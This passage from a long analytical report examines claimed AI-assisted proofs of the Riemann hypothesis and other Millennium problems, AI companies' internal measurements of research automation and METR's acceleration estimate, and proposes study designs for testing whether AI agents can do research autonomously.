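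If so, the prize question has the same answer either way, but mathematicians who want to learn from the proof could spend months on a paper that nobody has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is even harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. Their result concerns mathematical texts in general, so people can still compare one particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

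### The Riemann hypothesis

The next major claim was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He hasn't released the written versions, which run to more than 250,000 pages.

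*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions about such code that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. The Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four within a day. The table combines details from Torres, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

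| Question | What the checkers found |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement match the real conjecture? | It is identical to the definition that Mathlib already contained |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people recompiled it, and all 175,187 modules passed |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two comparison tools confirmed that it does, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms |
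| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof |

Only the first question needs mathematical judgement. A computer can confirm that two formal statements are identical, but people had to decide that Mathlib's definition matches what Riemann meant. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that checking a proof with several kernels is useful because programmers wrote them in different languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

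Independent checking in Lean settles whether the theorem is true, but not how much credit Claude deserves for finding the proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but Torres cites Quanta's description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. That guidance makes the result a joint discovery rather than autonomous science, even if Claude did most of the mathematics. The main evidence on how they divided the work is Alpöge's own account, and he works for a company that was about to go public.

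OpenAI has also claimed half of a third Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first half asks whether the theory is mathematically sound. This was the state of the main claims in late November 2026:

| Claim | What is public | State of review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | A paper and Lean code that don't match | Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review |
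| Yang–Mills, first half (OpenAI) | About a million lines of Lean, but not the 1,147-page written proof | Five physicists, whom OpenAI convened, declared themselves satisfied on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 17 million lines of Lean | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, but Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | A 79-page paper without a data file needed for a key step | Nobody outside the team had checked it |

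Clay's caution doesn't mean it has found a mistake, since its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. The Yang–Mills physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. A team could now produce a proof that passes every mechanical check years before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

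### Problems the models didn't solve

In October 2026, OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Torres cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. That suggests very little human steering on each problem, but the count can't show how reliable the model is without the number of problems it failed to solve.

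Fixed sets of problems give a better idea of how often AI succeeds. Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical questions, and Anthropic says that agents now solve several a month that had been open for decades. On Epoch AI's set of 68 Erdős problems, however, GPT-6 Astra solved only two within a fixed budget. Both can be true because many people are trying many of the problems, often with more computing power, and they report their successes.

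A low success rate matters much less when results are easy to check. If a model solves 3% of problems and tries 1,000, it will solve about 30, and Lean can identify these automatically if the model formalizes its proofs. But if 3% of a model's ideas about why pupils miss school are good, a town would have to investigate about 1,000 ideas to find 30 good ones. That could take decades, so the model would be nearly useless for advising schools, even though the same success rate would make it productive in mathematics.

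OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have had to pay $15 million for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the agents' failure on those problems shows little about what they could do with the resources used on Navier–Stokes.

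### Whether mathematics counts against the claim

Mathematics is research, and the Riemann hypothesis was its most famous open problem. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize it partly because solving it would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Finding a long proof also takes much of what people call research judgement, because an agent has to guess which intermediate statements are true, decide which would help and give up on approaches that won't work. Agents that could only apply known techniques to tidy exercises shouldn't have been able to do this.

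The Navier–Stokes proof is especially hard to reconcile with the claim, because people appear to have contributed little after choosing the problem. It also counts against the idea that agents fail at research simply because the work is long. The agents sustained an argument for 88 hours, far beyond the 16-hour limit of what METR considers reliable measurement, though with up to 10,000 agents in one group. Lean did not obviously guide them, since OpenAI describes the formalization as a separate step after the agents had reached their solution. So the agents could apparently judge much of their own reasoning before it was formally verified.

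On the other hand, mathematicians had already done most of the work of choosing the question. They had stated the prize problem exactly, agreed that it was important, and knew what a solution would look like. Even if Lean didn't guide the search, developers can train models on mathematics with automatic checks, as they do on code. Schwartz argues that most of science isn't like this, because scientists can't fully state their problems or check their answers with certainty. Collins would count mathematics among the closed domains that his argument exempts. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

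AI can now do research in mathematics, at least when people set the problem. But these results give little reason to expect the same success in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer, and the enzyme case shows how much slower and more disputed discovery is there. Even after a checker accepts a mathematical proof, someone still has to work out what the new ideas are and where else they apply. So far, most of that work on Alpöge's proof has been left to people.

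The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, would be a good test of whether AI can do more than finish research programmes that people began. The proof of the first half extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped formulate the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished that proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable work to build on for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

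## What AI companies measure inside their own research

Some AI companies now publish figures on how agents perform on the ordinary research tasks their staff give them, including how often the agents fail. The staff are experts who want the results, and they often use models that nobody outside the company can try. This makes the figures some of the most direct evidence on whether AI can do research, at least research on AI. But the companies sell the agents, and outsiders can check very little of what they report.

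### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had one. It uses "intern" to mean a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

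An intern in this sense doesn't have to work alone, and the definition doesn't include a minimum success rate. OpenAI says people still choose what to work on, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't separate substantive corrections from minor requests, so some of those tasks may have needed very little help.

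In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, each researcher's agents were running for 5.7 workdays a day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the median researcher's use would have cost about $2,400 a day at public prices. eWeek points out that such figures show how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, an agent may run all night on a task that a person would have dropped after ten minutes.

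OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, which suggests that people did the planning themselves, although the measure counts text and planning takes few words. In the school example, choosing the research question could take one sentence, while cleaning the registers might take thousands of lines of code.

### How often the agents succeed

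On 18 November, OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how often agents completed tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate doubled for tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled for tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data makes the agents look much less impressive. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he notes that from January to July the agents succeeded alone on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. His November article puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for vague tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

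Both descriptions can be right. Applying METR's time-horizon curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives the length of task that a model would complete at any chosen success rate. The last two rows of the table are calculated this way from the first two, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
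| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents finished many more long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones. Two success rates are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range they cover. Still, the October figure is close to Naam's.

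The horizon that matters depends on how the agent is used. A researcher who checks the results can benefit a great deal from an agent that completes half of its three-hour tasks. An agent working alone has to complete many tasks in sequence, so its failures on short ones would quickly add up.

Naam also compares the 15 minutes with the four-hour 80% horizon implied by GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores, and concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. Part of that difference probably comes from how task length is defined, since METR times skilled newcomers, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. In OpenAI's September analysis, a model also estimated the task lengths and judged the outcomes. Naam accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

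The trend is uncertain too. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The figures could also understate the improvement, because researchers may give better agents harder work.

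OpenAI's results by type of work don't fit a simple division between coding and science. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded alone on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 58% of analytical tasks, but on only 43% of tasks building research infrastructure and 25% of tasks writing software to run models. The software tasks may have been longer, so the figures don't show that agents analyse better than they program. They do count against the broad claim that AI has mastered coding, because OpenAI's staff have some of the best agents in the world and still can't leave most of this programming to them.

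### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

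These are only a few recollections, but they concern the part of research that agents supposedly can't do, and the company thought the work was worth putting into its best model. In them, agents contributed to ideas but did not yet choose a direction without a person in the conversation. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

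Anthropic measures how much of its work Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- **AL3, "collaborates".** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
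- **AL5.** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

An agent could therefore count as "leading" even if a person chose the question and corrected its method. For example, an official might ask it whether later school start times had reduced absences, then correct its choice of comparison schools. Work at AL4 needn't be autonomous science, and the 26% covers engineering as well as research.

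Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work. A Claude model might rate Claude's contribution too generously, especially if staff write more about agents' successes than about the corrections agents needed. A constant bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in how staff describe their work could explain part of the rise. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants others to be able to reproduce the method and third parties to validate it.

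### Whether progress has doubled

It matters more whether all this help produces better models sooner. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above two was also plausible.

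METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

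METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, but METR also had data on unreleased models. The estimate depends heavily on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and falling to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

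METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Anthropic's August statement therefore still roughly holds if it refers only to AI's contribution, but the estimate is far too uncertain to rule out a doubling. METR's Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

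There are also reasons to think the acceleration is smaller. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, Naam reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) wasn't the cause, but other kinds of spending could still have contributed. OpenAI's own capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry's best models since late 2024, but far from double.

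Staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence, and judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey the same way in May (METR, 2026). Developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

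OpenAI put the question more cleverly by asking 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents raise each person's output by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This estimate is still an opinion, but it is far more believable than 12.

### What faster coding can do

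Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes four hours and the rest still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours and is about 1.56 times faster. Coding is now about 6% of the project's time, so even making it instantaneous would raise the speedup only to 1.67.

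To double the speed of research, agents have to speed up more than half of it:

| How much faster agents make their part | Share needed to double the overall speed | Share needed to triple it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 67% | 89% |
| 10 times | 56% | 74% |
| Instantaneous | 50% | 67% |

Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but this has not made the company's research five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic calls its situation a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall gain. At Anthropic, that limit is now human code review. By the same law, a 12-fold speedup would require agents to make at least 92% of a person's work instantaneous.

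The law also explains how agents could greatly speed up research without working autonomously. They would produce a speedup of 1.7 by doing a little under half of the work ten times faster. That work could be writing code and watching training runs, while people made every decision about what to study. METR's findings are consistent with this. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

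But METR measured how fast the models improved, not how fast people did research. Suppose half of the earlier improvement came from larger training runs, whose growth hasn't accelerated. To raise the total rate by a factor of 1.7, AI would then have to make the research about 2.4 times faster, which means doing about two-thirds of it at ten times the speed. Coding makes up less than two-thirds of most researchers' work.

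Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work. When experiments become easier to run, a researcher may run ten rough ones instead of thinking hard about which one to run. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per experimenter in August, though the available computing power had also grown. To the extent that running more experiments can replace judgement, agents could speed up research more than the law implies without better judgement of their own.

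### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Recursive self-improvement is when AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Naam estimates that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, each point of improvement leads to *r* further points. The gains continue indefinitely if *r* is at least 1, and otherwise add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement. Naam's estimate corresponds to an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10-point improvement would eventually total 11 to 12.5 points.

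Garicano and Imas's model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with this line of argument. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models suddenly became good at, since much of it is persistent work through many promising but neglected ideas. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this because its understanding had changed several times.

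The evidence on current agents favours Naam, because a loop without people would need reliable agents, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many short tasks. This is weaker evidence about how long agents will remain unreliable. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength also predates METR's assessment, which found more acceleration than most METR staff had expected.

### Incentives and missing evidence

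Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined its own goal for the research intern, took the measurements and announced the result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies benefit if investors believe that their models are speeding up their research. But a company that admits to crossing a threshold in its own safety policy invites demands to slow down, which gives it a reason to report a figure just under two.

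METR's assessment is the closest thing to an outside check. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still cannot test the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

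No outside group has repeated any of these measurements. Google's chart gives some support to OpenAI's, because it also shows agents that were reliable only on very short tasks, but Google graded itself too. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Those evaluators could sample the work rated AL4 and count how often a person had to correct its substance.

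## A study that could settle the question

The argument has lasted partly because neither half of the claim specifies what result would refute it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a deliberately vague version of the optimistic view, that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, with some supervision and some rate of success. Hardly anyone could dispute that now, but people disagree about stronger versions, and two people can interpret each "some" differently without noticing. Before anyone runs an agent, a decisive study has to specify the tools, tasks, fields, expense, supervision and success rate, and say which results would count against each side.

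### A contest in software engineering

Organisers could ask the maintainers of 40 software projects to each name one job that they want done and nobody has started. The requests should be as vague as real ones. For example, a town's education office might write only that "the absence reports are wrong again".

1. An agent and an experienced engineer do the job separately. Both can put written questions to the customer, who doesn't know which is which.
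2. The maintainers review both versions without knowing who wrote them, and each side can revise its work and resubmit.
3. Three months later, the customer asks for a change that nobody had mentioned. Each side extends its own version.
4. The maintainers choose the version they would rather keep.

The second step corrects an unfairness in METR's study of maintainers, which gave agents only one attempt. The third tests maintenance. Orlanski examined how two models from early 2026 did on SlopCodeBench, where agents keep extending their own code. Claude Opus 4.6 copied and pasted, GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction, and both ended up with oversized functions and code whose structure kept getting worse. Newer models may do better, but a contest that stopped at the first working version couldn't show whether they do.

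Some of the jobs should involve more than code. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes what it takes to release even a simple iPhone app. Someone has to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill out Apple's forms and pass Apple's review.

This contest tests the broad reading of coding supremacy. The organisers can reuse the same jobs to test the narrow reading. Once the customer has answered everyone's questions, the organisers write a complete specification with tests and give it to a new engineer and a fresh copy of the agent. The version that meets the specification wins, and if both do, the faster one wins.

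If the two sides were equally good, each would win about 20 of the 40 jobs, and a given side would win 27 or more only about 2% of the time. The specified jobs would test the narrow reading and the vague ones the broad reading. In either test, at least 27 wins for the engineers would refute the reading, and at least 27 for AI would establish it. A result in between would leave the question open, though the agents might still be a better buy because they cost less.

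A third group of engineers should work with agents. If maintainers clearly preferred this group's versions to those of agents working alone, people would still be adding something, even if agents alone beat unaided engineers. The organisers should also assign the jobs themselves, because developers in METR's follow-up experiment held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### What First Proof has already worked out

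The closest existing model for a test of research comes from mathematics. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ten questions from the research of eleven mathematicians. The mathematicians had the answers but had never shared the questions publicly, and they kept the answers encrypted until people had tried their AI systems on the questions.

That dealt with contamination, but the organisers couldn't control how entrants worked. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts for the company to present. According to Scientific American, several other entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could then judge how much of the work was human.

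For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, allowed no interaction after the start, and published the logs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also describes rules for the people who supplied problems. They could discuss a problem with an AI system only if the provider kept none of the data, and they couldn't work for AI companies during the project. The first rule would have prevented much of the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system.

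In the third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly for $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a harness that combines Astra with other models, answered nine correctly for $1,888. Neither system had human help. Wrong answers lost marks, so a system had a reason to return nothing when it was unsure, an option that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not have.

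First Proof has two limitations as a model for other research. It includes no human competitors. Nature reported that the systems in the second batch fell short of top mathematicians, but no mathematician attempted all ten problems under the same conditions. Each contributor had solved their own problem, with no 24-hour limit. The test also supplies precise questions, so it doesn't measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider these at least as important as proofs, but write that they have no concrete proposals yet for measuring them.

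### Whole research projects

A study of science in general could begin with 30 unpublished questions from scientists in different fields. An AI agent would work on each question alone, and a team from another laboratory would work on it separately, with the same deadline and the same budget for experiments. The scientist who contributed the question would help grade the results but wouldn't compete.

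The human teams should be allowed to use the same agent for their coding. If AI has mastered coding but not science, this gives the clearest comparison, because any advantage the teams have must come from what the people add. Without human teams, the agent's failure could mean that the question was too hard or the grading too strict.

The organisers should register every run before it starts and report all of them. This prevents a team from presenting its best attempt as typical.

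They should also keep every message a person sends to the agent, and have someone who hasn't seen the results classify each one as logistical or substantive. Otherwise the agent may get credit for a person's idea. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as the extra day Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents. Nobody corrected the research, but the decision to continue depended on how good the drafts were. The fairest solution is to report the success rate twice, once counting such cases as logistical and once as substantive.

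Graders shouldn't know whether a paper came from people or an agent, because they may be harsher on AI or more easily impressed by it. First Proof's referees didn't know which system had written a solution, but all the solutions came from AI, so hiding the system couldn't remove a bias for or against AI in general.

Using AI judges would take much less work than using human ones. Lee and colleagues used AI to grade all 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* in 63 hours of computing. However, when each judge graded the same 52 submissions four times, Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 57.7%. People should therefore make the final decisions, although that takes a lot of work. In Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid describes the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the main findings of First Proof's second batch.

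Next, a programmer from neither side should rerun the code on a clean computer and trace the main numbers to its output. This catches invented results and numbers from the wrong experiment, but not code that correctly calculates the wrong thing. For example, rerunning the agents' code from Eulig's particle simulation would have produced the same misleading percentages. Trying the method on new data would give the reviewers a better chance of noticing such errors.

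If a paper makes a claim about the physical world, an outside laboratory should test it by following the written protocol exactly. The test guards against results that hold only in a simulation. Following the protocol exactly also prevents a good technician from quietly fixing an impossible step, which would correct the substance of the work.

Finally, the organisers should check after two years whether other scientists have used the results. Graders can mistake a fashionable idea for an important one, but they are less likely to misjudge a method that five laboratories have since adopted.

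### Questions that agents choose

To see whether agents can choose worthwhile questions, the organisers could give agents and human teams the same broad field and ask each for a proposal. Blinded experts would rate the proposals. Then both sides would carry out both sets of proposals, which gives four combinations:

| | Agents do the research | People do the research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' questions | Fully autonomous science | Tests the agents' choice of question |
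| People's questions | Tests the agents' research | Ordinary science |

If people got good results from their own questions but not from the agents' questions, the likely problem would be how agents choose questions. If people did well with both sets of questions and agents did badly with both, the problem would be how agents carry out the research. Existing tests can't separate these two problems, because a system that chooses a poor question and then studies it badly produces only one bad paper.

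*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* found that the kind of research an agent produced changed with the one or two sentences that told it which area to work in. The organisers should therefore use several wordings and choose them before the study starts, so that nobody can hint at a promising topic.

### How many projects are enough

When an agent fails at every project, its true success rate could still be well above zero. The usual 95% limit is the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

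(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ

Kirgis and colleagues' main test had no successes in two projects, so *p* is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. If the two rejections are counted only as failures, they can't rule out an agent that succeeds three times in four. The papers failed so badly that the rejections are stronger evidence than this, but turning "strong reject" into a probability would take a larger sample.

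In *Into the Unknown*, each agent had no valid submissions in 15 problems, which gives a limit of 18%. Nine agents worked on each problem. If one of a problem's requirements is nearly impossible, all nine fail for the same reason, and the last eight failures add almost no information. Using all 135 submissions would lower the limit to 2.2%, which could therefore be too low.

A standard correction divides the number of submissions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per problem and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same problem. With *m* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 135 submissions count as 135/5, or 27 independent ones, and the limit is about 11%. With *ρ* = 1, they count as 15. We can't estimate *ρ* from these results because every submission failed. Pooling also mixes strong agents with weak ones, so the pooled limit wouldn't apply to Astra in particular. Even the 15 problems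 may not be fully independent, since they came from only ten scientists.

If an agent succeeds in 20 of 30 projects, its observed success rate is 67%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 83%. The study would need around 85 projects to narrow that to about 10 points either way. For the same reason, First Proof's ten problems are too few to rank systems precisely. Nine correct answers are compatible with success rates from 55% to almost 100%, and seven with rates from 35% to 93%.

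Comparing agents with people is even harder. Suppose people succeed on 26 of 30 questions and agents on 20, with nine questions that only people get right and three that only agents get right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. A study of 30 questions could therefore reveal a large gap between agents and people but not a moderate one.

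It could still refute the claim that agents can't do research on their own. One success wouldn't be enough, because graders make mistakes. If they wrongly pass 5% of bad papers, there is a 79% chance that they will pass at least one out of 30. The chance that they will pass five or more is less than 2%, so five clean successes would be a reasonable threshold to set beforehand. The organisers would have to measure the graders' error rate by mixing in papers with known flaws. To show that the rate is below 5%, the graders would have to reject 59 such papers without passing any. Archives of existing AI-written papers could easily supply that many.

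### How existing studies compare

The table compares six studies of research by AI, including the alphaXiv community and the AI Scientist's papers at ICLR.

| Study | Questions | Every run reported? | Human help | Graders blind to human or AI authorship? | Who checked the code? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2, unpublished | Yes | Logged, none substantive | No | The researchers read it |
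| Lee and colleagues | 15, unpublished | Yes | Restarts | No, all papers were by AI | An AI judge compared it with the paper and logs |
| Du and Chung, main test | 3, published | Yes | None | No, all reports were by AI | The grader scored only the reports |
| First Proof, third batch | 10, unpublished | Yes | None | No, all solutions were by AI | Referees checked proofs instead |
| AlphaXiv community | 936, chosen by agents | Unclear | Reported by the laboratories | Yes, but the judges were AI | Agents, in some cases |
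| AI Scientist at ICLR | 3, chosen by the system | No | People picked promising outputs | Yes | The team that built the system |

None of the six studies gave human teams the same questions and resources, and none included a laboratory experiment. The two studies whose graders couldn't see who had written a paper have the least reliable records of human involvement or failed attempts. Organisers could avoid this problem by keeping full logs and hiding them from the graders until the end.

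### Objections to the design

Blinding may fail because AI-written papers are often easy to recognise. The persona paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, while the human authors' paper had 15 figures and cited 52 works. First Proof's referees noticed that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps meticulously and skip over the hardest ones. A common template would hide some of these differences, but an editor who rewrote the papers might also fix their flaws. At the least, graders should guess whether a human or an AI wrote each paper. If they guess correctly for 39 or more of 60 papers, they can probably tell the difference, and the reruns and laboratory tests should then count for more than the graders' opinions.

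Two years may also be too short to judge importance, and other scientists may cite a result mainly because an AI found it. To avoid the second problem, the organisers could publish all 60 papers together and announce that agents wrote half of them, without saying which half until the two years were up. The human authors would have to wait that long for credit, which would be hardest on junior scientists who need it to get a job.

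By then, the agents would be out of date. The organisers can avoid part of the delay by having human teams start months earlier and running the newest agents just before grading. First Proof tested its third batch from 2 to 5 October and published the results on 14 October, although short proofs are much quicker to assess than experiments. Kirgis's group plans to repeat its shadow evaluations regularly, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Regular rounds make more sense than one large study, as long as each round uses new questions of similar difficulty.

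Even regular tests may miss the best systems. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, and OpenAI used an internal model for its Navier–Stokes proof. A poor result for public models would be weak evidence about restricted or internal ones.

Some critics might not accept any result. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) predicted years of "messy middle ground", in which some experts call AI's ideas groundbreaking and others call them obvious. It argued that "useful" and even "novel" are partly matters of taste, and that it's hard to work out afterwards how much credit the model deserves. The prediction has held up fairly well, since people can still argue about Claude's share of the credit even for the Riemann proof. A log of interventions would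 settle much of the dispute over credit, but people would still disagree about which results are interesting.

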